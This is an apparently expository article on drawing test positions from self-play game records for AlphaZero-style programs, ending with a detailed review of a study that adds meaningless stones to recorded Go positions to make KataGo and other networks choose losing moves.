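# Self-play game records as a source of test positions for game-playing AI

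## Self-play records and what a test position needs

In self-play training, a game-playing program plays both sides of every game and learns from the results. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned this way, starting from random moves and given only the rules. KataGo, an open-source Go program, follows the same design with much less computation. Such training produces millions of games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 44 million for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go.

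A self-play record stores the moves of a game that a program played against itself, so it also provides a list of positions. A position here means the board and the side to move, plus the earlier moves if the program uses them. Anyone with the records can give a position from them to a program (the target agent) and check the move it chooses or the result it predicts. How useful this check is depends on how the position got into the record, which depends on how training works.

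### How a game becomes a record

AlphaZero's policy-value network takes a position s and returns a policy p, which is a list of move probabilities, and a value v between −1 and 1. The value estimates the final result for the side to move, where 1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss.

That is only a first guess, and tree search works on it. Monte Carlo tree search runs a fixed budget of simulations, also called visits. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move a with the highest

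Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value found so far behind the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and the two N's count the simulations that have passed through the position and through the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Because the second term shrinks as the move is visited more, a move with a high probability is searched early but keeps getting visits only if its average stays high. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average of every move on the path. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a network whose first choice is a capture that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply, the capture's average drops, and the remaining visits go to a safer move.

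AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each training move. Its Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, ran 1,600, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. When the budget runs out, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write the rule as

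π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b and τ is the temperature. Suppose a search of 100 visits gives three moves 60, 30 and 10. At τ = 1 the exponent is 1 and the probabilities are simply the shares. At τ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, the counts become 3,600, 900 and 100, and dividing by their total of 4,600 gives the last column.

| Move | Visits | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
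|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 78.3% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 19.6% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 2.2% |

As τ falls towards 0 the program always plays A. Above 1 the choice evens out.

When the game ends, the program stores a triple (s, π, z) for each position, where s is the position, π is the search probabilities, and z is the final result as seen by the side to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the network's value v towards the result z, and the second term pulls its move probabilities p towards π. The updated network guides the next games.

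Some self-play records have no search probabilities for a tester to compare a new answer with. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go program trained without any search. QZero stores the position, the move, the reward, the next position and a marker for the end of the game.

Even the fuller record holds only the positions that were played, while a search of 800 simulations can evaluate hundreds of positions with the network for each one played. AlphaGo Zero also resigned clearly lost games, except for a random 10% that it played to the end, so its records contain fewer hopeless late-game positions than if it had finished every game. In Braun's chess system, some games open with random moves. These are chosen without search, and the system does not store them as training examples.

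The board alone may not identify the position. AlphaZero's input includes the last eight board positions and, for chess, castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. Braun tried to save computation by merging positions reached by different move orders. Most of the apparent matches disappeared once he required exact equality, including in the fields that affect legal moves and draws. In a benchmark with an untrained network, merging avoided under 0.2% of network evaluations even at 10,000 searches per move. A board copied from a record without its history can therefore differ from the input the network received during the game.

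### Where the variety comes from

Without added randomness, a trained AlphaZero would play nearly the same game every time. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes it as approximately deterministic for a given search depth and number of simulations. Self-play archives contain millions of different games because the training procedure deliberately adds randomness and the player keeps changing.

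The program adds some of the randomness before the search. At the root of the tree, it replaces the network's probability p for each move with (1 − ε)p + εη, where η is that move's share of a random noise vector. AlphaGo Zero used ε = 0.25 and drew the noise from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which randomly divides a total of 1 among the moves. With a parameter that small, most of the noise falls on a few moves. If the network rates a move at 1% and the move receives 40% of the noise, its probability becomes 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.40, or just under 11%. The search will then try the move, though it can still reject it after a few visits. For chess and shogi, which have fewer legal moves, AlphaZero used parameters of 0.3 and 0.15, which spread the noise more evenly.

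The choice of the move itself adds more randomness. AlphaGo Zero sampled its first 30 moves at τ = 1 and after that always played the most-visited move. The chess versions of AlphaZero that Tomašev and colleagues trained did the same for the first 30 plies (a ply is one move by one side). After the cut-off, only the root noise can divert a game from the moves that the network and the search would otherwise choose. Trudeau and Bowling's data show the effect in Connect Four, where their standard AlphaZero sampled the first ten moves. Their curve of distinct positions visited against depth in the game bent abruptly downward at move ten. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out that ordinary AlphaZero training also begins every game from the empty board. Some later systems start some of their games from stored positions.

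The network also changes during training, so the archive of a single run mixes weak and strong play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and Silver and colleagues show three of them. After three hours of training, the program captures stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. At 19 hours it plays with a grasp of territory and of which groups can survive, and at 70 hours it produces a balanced game with several fights, decided by half a point. A tester who samples evenly from the whole run gets a fair number of positions that only a weak player would reach.

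The training procedure guards against this by dropping old games from the training data. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its latest 500,000 games, about a tenth of the three-day total, and a new network took over generating games only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game trial against the current best. AlphaZero dropped the trial and kept updating one network. Braun's store grows from 600,000 towards 20 million positions. It starts small so that new games quickly replace the weakest early play. Someone who builds a test from the archive has to choose by hand which games to use, and needs to know which network played each one.

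### Position distribution and distribution shift

Temperature, noise, search budget and network together fix a position distribution: how often each position occurs when given players play each other. In games without dice each move leads to exactly one next position, so the chance that a game follows a particular line is the product of the move probabilities along it:

P(line) = π(a₁ | s₀) × π(a₂ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ₋₁)

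The chance that a game reaches position s is the sum of these products over every line that arrives at s for the first time. In self-play, every factor comes from the same policy. When two different players meet, the factors alternate between their policies, which can make s far more or less likely.

Lowering τ can make a position much rarer, because the probabilities of the moves leading to it are multiplied together. If reaching a position takes three moves like C in the table above, and everything else on the way is certain, a game at τ = 1 reaches it with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. At τ = 0.5 the probability is about one in 97,000. Over 4.9 million games, the position would occur about 4,900 times at τ = 1, about 50 times at τ = 0.5, and never with τ near 0. Real visit counts vary from game to game, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. Still, a position's absence from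 a record is weak evidence that it is absurd or bad, since it may come right after a move that the program ranks third.

The search rule also affects which positions self-play records contain. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a modified search that steers self-play into positions the network misjudges. In its example, the network rates a slightly tricky position as good for White although Black stands better. Standard search passes over this position, so it never enters the training games, even though a tester would want it. The example is a single game, so it does not show how common such omissions are.

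Distribution shift is a difference between the positions an agent was trained on and those it meets in a test or in use. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) measures its effect on language models rather than self-play agents. It compares 500 positions from within the expected distribution, 500 near it, and 500 far outside it, made by placing pieces at random. The models played more illegal moves on the random boards, but the side to move was in check in 54.0% of those boards, against 0.4% of the ordinary ones, and the models were bad at answering checks. Excluding positions in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on the near positions to 51.7% on the random ones, so unfamiliarity had an effect, though a smaller one than the raw comparison suggests. Any test on unusual positions runs the same risk, because they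 tend to be unusual in several ways at once, some of which make a position harder for every player.

AlphaZero has trouble with positions unlike those in its ordinary games. The Penrose set is a collection of difficult chess positions. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), a version of AlphaZero trained partly from 36 of these puzzles scored 11.76% on the 17 held-out puzzles, equivalent to solving two.

### Three places to find positions

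Natural positions are ones that occurred in a recorded game. A tester can take them from the target's self-play, another program's games, or games between people.

Only the target's own records are certain to contain what the target itself plays, but a program plays differently in training than in a match. Noise and sampling are on in training and usually off in matches, and the search budget may change too. Tomašev and colleagues report that when AlphaZero played itself at classical chess, White's average score was 54.1% in training games at the end of the run, 51.8% in games at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. Records represent the target's play most closely when they come from the final network and the settings under which people will use it.

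Another program's records are often easier to get than the target's own, and they let a tester try several targets on the same positions. But two programs of equal strength can favour different openings, so positions that are common in one program's games may almost never occur in the other's. The tester can check for this only by comparing the borrowed positions with the target's own games.

Human games are plentiful, and people find their positions easy to interpret. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), for instance, draws 100 chess positions at random from master-level games. It is unclear in each case how well such positions suit a self-play agent. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate human Go players. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat the player that used it within its first 24 hours of training.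 They took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play. If so, human games will contain many positions that AlphaGo Zero would have avoided by playing differently some moves earlier.

### The reference answer and the weights

To work as a test, a position needs a reference answer, which is the move or value that the tester takes as correct, and a rule for how much the position counts.

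The reference can come from a solver, an endgame table, a stronger search or a human judge. For simple questions, such as whether a move is legal, the rules of the game are enough. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a chess network still produces legal moves on boards unlike those it learned from. Move quality is usually judged by a stronger search. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds Go tests for language models from a public collection of game records, gives KataGo 1,000 visits for each candidate move and keeps the full move history. It compares moves first by expected score margin and then by win rate, because win rate barely changes once one side is far ahead.

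A deeper search by the same program is a convenient but limited reference. Braun found that his network chose the same best move with 600 visits as with 10,000 in 72.4% of positions. This figure measures how often the extra search changes the chosen move. If the network misjudges a position so badly that 10,000 visits don't correct the error, both searches choose the same wrong move and their agreement counts as a success.

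The result of the recorded game can also serve as a reference, but it is noisy because a later blunder or exploratory move can reverse the outcome of a winning position. The common measure for predicted results is the value error, the squared difference between the network's value and the reference. A network that gives 0.8 to a lost position (−1) has an error of (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24, near the maximum of 4.

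The choice of weights can completely change how accurate a network appears. Suppose that a test set comes from 1,000 recorded occurrences, in which one opening position appears 990 times with a value error of 0.01, and ten rare positions appear once each with an error of 1. Weighted by occurrence, the average error is about 0.02, and the network looks excellent. With equal weight for each distinct position, the average is 0.91. Both averages are correct, but the first measures the program's errors in ordinary play, while the second measures its competence across the whole set, including the many positions it hardly ever sees.

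A filter is also a weighting, one that gives some positions a weight of zero. The 100 positions in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* had to have a best move worth between 0.75 and 1.25 pawns to the side to move, which removes both level positions and won ones. Draws from a training store may already be weighted. Braun makes 70% of his draws in favour of positions where the search changed the network's probabilities most, and the other 30% at random, so a test set copied from his training batches would over-represent positions that were difficult for the network. Neighbouring positions from one game also resemble each other closely, so a thousand positions from twenty games carry much less information than a thousand from a thousand games.

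### Position tests and match results

Developers mostly measure game programs by having them play matches. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, and lost none. Developers can use such scores to calculate Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. A match needs no reference answers because the rules decide who won. It weights positions by how often the two opponents reach them.

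A match result depends on the opponents. Braun rated his program, playing without search, at 1,658 from games against one setting of Stockfish and at 1,717 from games against another, though that gap is well within the statistical uncertainty of 100-game matches. The score also doesn't show where the errors occurred. A lost game contains at least one mistake and perhaps a dozen, and a won game may contain several that the opponent failed to punish. Nor can the score reflect a weakness in positions that never arise in the games.

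Position tests can locate errors, but they are a poor guide to strength. The network that imitated human players scored higher on a test that used the human move as the reference answer, but it lost in actual play. When Silver and colleagues merged separate policy and value networks into one, accuracy on professional moves fell slightly while playing strength rose by around 600 Elo points. The problem remains even with a better reference. Braun built a controller that shifted search effort between positions, which brought the stored probabilities closer to those of a deep search, but the programs trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable ones. He uses tests on stored data to screen ideas with little computation, then plays matches to find out whether the program has improved.

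## AlphaGo Zero's training games as the base for altered Go positions

A program that plays better than any human is hard to test on single positions, because no human reliably knows the right move. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, avoid most of this difficulty by starting from a position in a recorded game that the program already plays well. They add one or two stones that should not affect the result, then check whether the program chooses a bad move or misjudges who is winning. If the stones really don't affect the result, the right answer is the same as before, so the tester knows it in advance.

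The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Every change to a Go board is visible, so Lan and colleagues needed another sense in which a change can be small. Much of their method is devoted to defining that sense and checking it by computer.

One of the positions that Lan and colleagues altered comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. The target is KataGo, searching with 50 simulations. On the recorded board, KataGo, as Black, plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. When Lan and colleagues add useless stones at B19 and P1, on opposite edges of the board, KataGo instead plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger capture. Even an amateur can see that E1 is still the better move.

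The mistake starts in the network, which now gives E1 too low a probability for 50 simulations to correct. The search formula in the previous section shows how this can happen. In an invented example, the network gives the right move a probability of 0.002 and a wrong move 0.9, and both start with the same average value. After 49 simulations, 40 of them on the wrong move, the exploration term is 0.002 × 7 × c = 0.014c for the right move and 0.9 × 7 × c / 41, or about 0.15c, for the wrong one, so the search stays with the wrong move. After 784 simulations, 700 of them on the wrong move, the terms are 0.056c and 0.036c, and the search tries the right move. More simulations can therefore correct a bad first guess, and Lan and colleagues rely on this when they choose a judge for the test.

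### The nineteen games

Lan and colleagues describe the games as training records from the 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero. (A block is a small stack of layers, and more blocks make a larger network.) According to DeepMind's description, which a reader quotes in Uberdude's forum thread *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind divided the 40-day training run into 20 periods and had the best player from each period play one game against itself, with two hours of thinking time. Lan and colleagues used 19 of these games, leaving out the first because random players produced it.

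These games are therefore not a sample of the millions from which AlphaGo Zero learned. Silver and colleagues report that the program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move in ordinary training games. The 19 games were played with two hours on the clock, which makes them closer to match play. They also represent each stage of the training run equally. If the periods were equally long, the earliest game comes from a version of the program about two days into training, and the last from a version that had nearly finished.

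### Stones that change nothing

A recorded position s is a list of moves a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. Lan and colleagues alter it by adding two more moves at the end:

s′ = a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, b₀, b₁

The test adds two moves to a recorded position so that the same player is to move before and after. In the one-stone version, one of the two moves is a pass, so the board gains a single stone. In the two-stone version, each side adds a stone. The test never replaces a recorded move, because Go moves have no equivalent of the synonyms that testers of language programs substitute for words.

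A second program, the examiner, decides whether the new stones matter. This is KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations per position. It supplies the reference answers for the whole test: a value V(s) for each position, here a win rate from 0 to 1, and a value Q(s,a) for each move. Lan and colleagues treat the altered position as equivalent to the original if

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

In the two-stone version, the examiner also evaluates the position with each stone added separately and the turn unchanged, and each win rate must stay within 0.1 of the original. A person can then confirm the equivalence by looking at one stone at a time, which is easier than judging the whole board twice.

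Lan and colleagues also restrict the added stones to settled territory. KataGo's network predicts the final owner of every point on a scale from −1 (certainly White) to 1 (certainly Black), and they add a stone only where the prediction is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Playing there usually wastes a turn, and people recognise such moves quickly.

A "meaningless" stone barely changes the win rate, but it may still gain something. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, an added white stone can capture a black stone and win a little territory, but not enough to affect the result. A stone that gains points is most likely to count as meaningless when one side has nearly won, because a few points then hardly change the win rate. Lan and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 0.1 because people found its results easier to understand.

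The examiner uses the same kind of network as the target, so the added stones may fool it too. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues give it a hint, the best move it found in the original position, written a*. They make the examiner play a* in the altered position, evaluate the board from the opponent's side, and keep the better of the two results:

V(s′) = max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*) )

Suppose the examiner values the original position at 0.90 but the altered one at only 0.55, because its search missed the winning move. After the examiner plays a*, the opponent's win rate is 0.12. The corrected value is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, which is within 0.1 of the original, so the position stays in the test. Without the hint, the examiner's search error would have caused the position to be rejected as changed.

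The hint can only raise the value for the side to move, so if the examiner overrates the altered position by more than the threshold allows, the test discards a position it should have kept. This makes the test miss some failures, but it doesn't create false ones.

### When the target counts as wrong

Lan and colleagues test the target's judgement of who is winning separately from its choice of move. They call the first test a value attack. Write v for the target's own estimate. The target must be nearly right before the change and badly wrong after it:

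|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ E

The error threshold, E, is 0.5 in the experiments on search budgets, and Lan and colleagues use 0.7 and 0.9 elsewhere. A gap of 0.5 in win rate is a gap of 1 on the scale from −1 to 1, so every failure in this test has a value error of at least 1 out of a possible 4.

The policy attack tests the target's choice of move. A Go position often has several good moves, so a different move doesn't prove an error, and the examiner instead measures how much value the target's move loses. The target fails if its move in the original position keeps the value within 0.15 of V(s) but its new move in the altered position is worth at least E less than the best play available. If the altered position is worth 0.90 and the examiner values the target's new move at 0.20, the loss is 0.70, which counts as a failure at E = 0.5.

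Two further conditions let a human judge who knows the target's old move compare it directly with the new one. The old move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must already have been bad on the original board. The policy attack also skips positions where the side to move has a win rate below E, because a mistake there can't turn a win into a loss.

### Searching a game backwards

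Lan and colleagues estimate that a game has about 300 positions and that each position has about 150 legal moves. Their games, which come from AlphaGo Zero and four other sources, yield about 600,000 altered positions each on average, even after they exclude added stones that matter and positions that are hard for the examiner's network to judge without search. Running 800 simulations on every altered position would take far too long.

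Lan and colleagues avoid most of this work with a simple inequality. Let e be the target's error on the altered position, and let d be the amount by which the examiner's value changes when the stones go on. A failure needs an e of at least E in size, while d can be at most 0.1 in size if the position is to count at all. The gap between the target's value for the altered position and the examiner's value for the original is e + d. Even if d pulls against e, it can cancel no more than 0.1 of it:

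|e + d| ≥ E − 0.1

The test can work out this gap before the examiner has seen the altered position.

The target's value for the altered position must therefore differ from the examiner's value for the original by at least E − 0.1. If V(s) = 0.90 and E = 0.5, the required gap is 0.4, so the target must give the altered position 0.50 or less (1.30 or more is impossible). If the target gives 0.72, the test drops the position without running the examiner on it. If the target gives 0.45, the examiner runs. Suppose it returns V(s′) = 0.88. The gap is then 0.43, which is less than E, so there is no failure. If the target had given 0.30, the gap would be 0.58 and the test would have found a failure in that game.

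Every real failure passes the filter, and Lan and colleagues found that it removed more than 99% of the altered positions. For the policy attack, they first check whether the target's new move would already have lost in the original position. This check, too, doesn't require the examiner to evaluate the altered board.

Lan and colleagues save more time by working backwards from the last position of a game. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, because the point it takes was no more settled then. Once the examiner finds that a stone matters, the search can normally skip it at earlier positions. They prove this under simplifying assumptions, including that an extra stone never hurts its owner. Together, the shortcuts usually made the search for failures in the bare networks about a hundred times faster than checking everything with the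 examiner, and 232 times faster in the policy test of KataGo's network at E = 0.7.

The search starts at the end of each game and stops at the first failure it finds, so the failures it collects will tend to come from late positions, where the board is nearly full and territory is settled. An even sample of all the failures in a game might look different.

### KataGo's results at five search budgets

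Lan and colleagues ran KataGo on the 19 AlphaGo Zero games with an error threshold of 0.5. With a budget of one simulation, KataGo uses its network without search. The table gives the number of games in which they found at least one failure. They tried two stones only if they found no failure with one, so the two-stone columns also count the games in which one stone was enough.

| Simulations | Value, one stone | Value, up to two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two stones |
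|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) | 16 (84%) | 19 (100%) |
| 5 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) | 19 (100%) |
| 10 | 17 (89%) | 18 (95%) | 18 (95%) | 19 (100%) |
| 25 | 16 (84%) | 17 (89%) | 15 (79%) | 19 (100%) |
| 50 | 10 (53%) | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) | 13 (68%) |

Search hardly helps at up to 25 simulations. When two stones could be added, every game contained a position in which KataGo played a move that turned a win into a loss. At 50 simulations, fewer games contain failures, with the steepest drop, from 15 games to 4, for bad moves after one added stone. Lan and colleagues also conclude that a very small search is less robust than the network alone, because policy failures with one added stone rise from 16 games to 19 at five simulations. The table gives little support for this claim, since the difference is only three games and disappears with two added stones.

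The abstract does not match the table. It gives 58% as the share of AlphaGo Zero games in which two added stones can make KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move. In the table, 58% is the result for misjudged values, and the result for losing moves is 68% (13 of 19 games). The version that Lan and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, contains the same table and sentence, and the conference's page for the paper repeats the sentence. They may have meant 58% as a minimum across both tests, since their introduction gives success rates "over 58%" with 50 simulations.

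Nineteen games are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77% for 11 out of 19, and from about 46% to 85% for 13 out of 19, so either result is compatible with a true rate of 50% or 75%. The intervals also assume that the games are independent draws from a larger collection, but these games come from a single training run, one from each stage.

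Fifty simulations is also far fewer than the 1,600 AlphaGo Zero used. Lan and colleagues defend the choice by noting that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was already superhuman at Go with 50. They show one bad move by a program with 100 simulations, but they report no success rates for more than 50. Because the rates fell between 25 and 50 simulations, it is risky to guess what they would be at 800. Testing more simulations would have taken a lot of computation. Finding value failures took about 41 runs of the examiner per game when KataGo used its network alone, and about 43,000 when it used 50 simulations.

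These results are for the 2022 version of KataGo. Its developers have trained many networks since then, but no published rerun of the test on networks from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so it is unknown how often current versions fail it.

### A failure rate per game

The search could try hundreds of thousands of altered positions in each game, and the game counts as a failure if any one of them produces an error. The percentages in the table therefore don't measure how often KataGo errs when someone adds a useless stone to a randomly chosen position.

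The number of positions the target evaluated gives a rough idea of how often failures occur. In the value test without search, KataGo failed in all 19 games after an average of 1,016 evaluations, or about one failure per thousand. With 50 simulations, it failed in 11 games, and the average was 76,426 evaluations per game. If that average includes the unsuccessful searches, there was one failure per 130,000 evaluations or so. The policy test at 50 simulations gives almost the same figure. The search works backwards and stops early, so these aren't rates from a random sample, but they are probably closer to an ordinary user's experience than the per-game failure rates of 58% and 68%.

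With a little search, KataGo handles nearly all altered positions correctly, but most games still yield at least one that it gets badly wrong. These errors matter less to someone reviewing games with KataGo, who will rarely meet such a position, than they would against an opponent who could choose the position and would need only one.

The rate also depends on which alterations the tester allows. When Lan and colleagues dropped the rule about settled territory, the share of AlphaGo Zero games in which KataGo's network played a losing move rose from 89% to 100% at the stricter threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.9, which counts only near-total reversals, the network had value failures in 62% of games and policy failures in 48% across their five sets of games.

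They ran the same tests on the networks of three other open-source programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four, and wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 simulations. It was also the hardest to push into a losing move, which worked in 55% of games against KataGo and in 75% to 77% against the others, with one stone and a threshold of 0.7. But despite its greater strength, KataGo's value estimates were easier to upset than those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, at 86% of games compared with 70% and 65%. These success rates cover human games as well as self-play, and they varied with the type of record.

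### What the human judges confirmed

To find out whether people would agree with the examiner's judgments, Lan and colleagues drew 100 failures at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateur players. The players were ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan (from a solid club player to a strong amateur).

The judges first looked at the added stones. For 90% of the alterations, they confirmed after brief thought that the stones were meaningless. They reached the same conclusion about the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. This is good evidence that the altered positions are equivalent to the originals and that the 0.1 threshold did not let many important stones through.

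Lan and colleagues then showed the judges the original board with the target's original move, and the altered board with its new one. The judges recognised the new move as a losing mistake in every case when the target was a network without search, and in 70% of cases when it used search. Lan and colleagues explain that a program that looks ahead avoids the crudest blunders, so its remaining mistakes are harder to see. In the example with 100 simulations, White should save a group of stones but plays elsewhere. The group then dies, but the judges found it hard to work out what would follow.

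The abstract is also imprecise here. It says that 90% of the examples lead the program to play an obviously inferior move, but that figure is for meaningless stones. The figures for inferior moves are 100% without search and 70% with it, and the 70% applies to the main result because KataGo was using search. If 70% holds at 50 simulations, people would recognise the mistake in about nine of the 13 games with losing moves, a little under half of the 19. For the other four, the only evidence of a mistake is the examiner's judgment. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 examples came from programs with search, so the 70% may be based on few cases.

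The judges also saw the right move before they judged the wrong one, which helped them. The experiment shows that amateurs can confirm KataGo's mistakes when someone points them out, but it did not test whether they would have found the right move themselves.

### KataGo as the judge of KataGo

Every target in the table is KataGo with at most 50 simulations, and the examiner is KataGo with 800, so the targets and the examiner may share misjudgements.

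The test is more vulnerable to examiner errors on the original position than on the altered one. On the altered position, a hint gives the examiner the answer from the original board, and human judges confirmed most of what it found. On the original position, the target counts as correct whenever its answer is close to the examiner's. If KataGo misreads a recorded position with both 50 and 800 simulations, the test uses the shared mistake as its reference answer.

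KataGo can misread a position even with far more search than the examiner had. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, an opponent trained to exploit KataGo's December 2023 network won 65% of its games even though KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Such misreadings are probably rare in AlphaGo Zero's games, where no player was trying to provoke them, but the test cannot detect them. Using another program as the examiner might not help much. An experienced player commenting under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* writes that current neural-network Go programs make the same severe misjudgements in the same final positions.

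### The last move as a cue

Lan and colleagues noticed in the failures that the networks relied heavily on the last move. In an altered position, the useless stones are the last moves in the network's input. In the example with E1, KataGo's network finds the right move if the same stones are input in a different order, with White's earlier move at E3 last.

This suggested a simple remedy. Lan and colleagues rearrange the move list so that an earlier move comes last, run the network on both versions, and average the two sets of move probabilities:

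p_robust(a) = ½ [ p(a | s) + p(a | s rearranged) ]

The method works only where the rearranged list is legal. In a repeat of the policy attack on KataGo's network with the 19 AlphaGo Zero games, it reduced the number of games in which the attack succeeded from 16 (84%) to 11 (58%) with one stone, and from 19 (100%) to 17 (89%) with up to two. Two evaluations of the network did better than an ordinary search with 25 simulations, which failed in 15 and 19 games respectively. The improvement takes little computation, but with two stones available the network still failed in nearly every game.

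This finding affects what the whole test measures. An altered position differs from its original in both its stones and its history, which ends with one or two moves that a strong player would not make. Some of the failures are reactions to that history and might disappear if the same board were reached through ordinary final moves. It is hard to tell how many from the remedy, because averaging two estimates tends to smooth out errors whatever the second one is. The paper reports no comparison with, for instance, averaging over a rotated copy of the board, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the move order itself.

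### NoGo, with the target's own games

The Go programs in this study (KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI) each trained on data other than the AlphaGo Zero games. The Go results show how KataGo performs on altered positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but not whether it would do better on positions from its own self-play.

Lan and colleagues did use the target's own games in one smaller experiment, on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. The target was the network of an AlphaZero-style program, playing on a 9×9 board without search, and the base positions came from 20 of its self-play games. The examiner was the same program with 800 simulations. Since NoGo has no human experts, they replaced the amateur judges with an older type of program that uses tree search without a neural network. This program ran 1,000 simulations per move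 and was far weaker than the target, having lost all 1,000 games against it.

A failure counted only if the much weaker program could verify the mistake. NoGo has no territory, so the rule about settled points did not apply. In 10 of the 20 games, the search found an altered position in which the target played a verifiable losing move. The confidence interval for this rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

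Familiar base positions therefore did not prevent the network from failing. Even when the original position comes from the target's own games, the altered one contains wasted moves, which any program playing to win rarely makes. The 50% isn't comparable with the 100% for KataGo's network, because each NoGo game offered about 10,000 altered positions instead of 600,000, and the NoGo failures had to pass an automatic check that the Go failures did not. Comparing own and borrowed records would require testing one program in one game on both sets of positions, which the study did not do.

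In one respect, the NoGo test checks mistakes better than a test that uses KataGo to check KataGo. The weak program that confirms a mistake shares no network with the target, so its confirmation is independent.

### What the recorded position adds

Lan and colleagues altered recorded positions rather than composing boards or using the collections of hard Go problems on which programs are known to fail. Those problems are hard for people too, and some take a program millions of simulations, so a failure on one shows only that the program is not perfect. The target program has just given a good answer to the recorded position, so difficulty can't explain a mistake on the nearly identical altered board. The random chess boards in the previous section lacked this control.

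Starting from a record also guarantees that the altered position is legal and can be reached by real moves, which matters for a program that people use to analyse any board. But the position may not arise easily in a game against the program. The target program is to move in both the original and the altered position, so it must have taken one of the two extra turns itself, either by playing a useless stone or by passing. An opponent controls only the other extra turn, so it can't force the position. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had found no systematic way to lead a program into the positions it gets wrong.

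## The same Go test on self-play games and on human games

Lan and colleagues altered six sets of game records, including AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. They ran the same test on games between two programs, between a program and people, and between people. If self-play positions are unusually hard or easy for Go programs, the self-play results should differ from the others.

The second set has 20 games between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program that began by learning from human games. The third has 20 games between Master and human champions. Two more sets come from the 2001 to 2020 finals of the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup, which gives players much less time to think. To represent amateurs, Lan and colleagues added randomly chosen games from Fox, a popular online server.

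The table shows the share of games with at least one failure at an error threshold of 0.7. Each figure is an average across the KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI networks, all playing without search.

| Games | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two stones | Misjudged value, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero self-play | 57% | 82% | 89% |
| AlphaGo Zero v. Master | 84% | 94% | 95% |
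| Master v. human champions | 51% | 80% | 81% |
| LG Cup finals | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Asian TV Cup finals | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Fox amateurs | 75% | 87% | 94% |

### Human or machine origin

With up to two added stones, the rates for losing moves range from 80% to 96%, with no clear split between programs and people. The two sets in which only programs played average 88%, and the three in which only people played average about 90%. The games between Master and the champions have the lowest rate in every column, whereas they should fall between the two groups if the type of player explained the differences.

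The sets are also small, with 19 or 20 games per source, so a single game changes one program's rate by about five percentage points. Averaging over four programs reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because all four were tested on the same games. If no alteration of a game makes one program fail, the same may well be true for the others. For a single program that failed in 16 of 20 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, which includes every rate in the two-stone column for losing moves except the LG Cup's.

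Lan and colleagues also give results for KataGo's network alone on four of the sources. The table shows losing moves at the same threshold, with the number of games calculated from the published rates.

| Games | One stone | Up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero self-play | 13 of 19 (68%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| AlphaGo Zero v. Master | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| LG Cup finals | 9 of 20 (45%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
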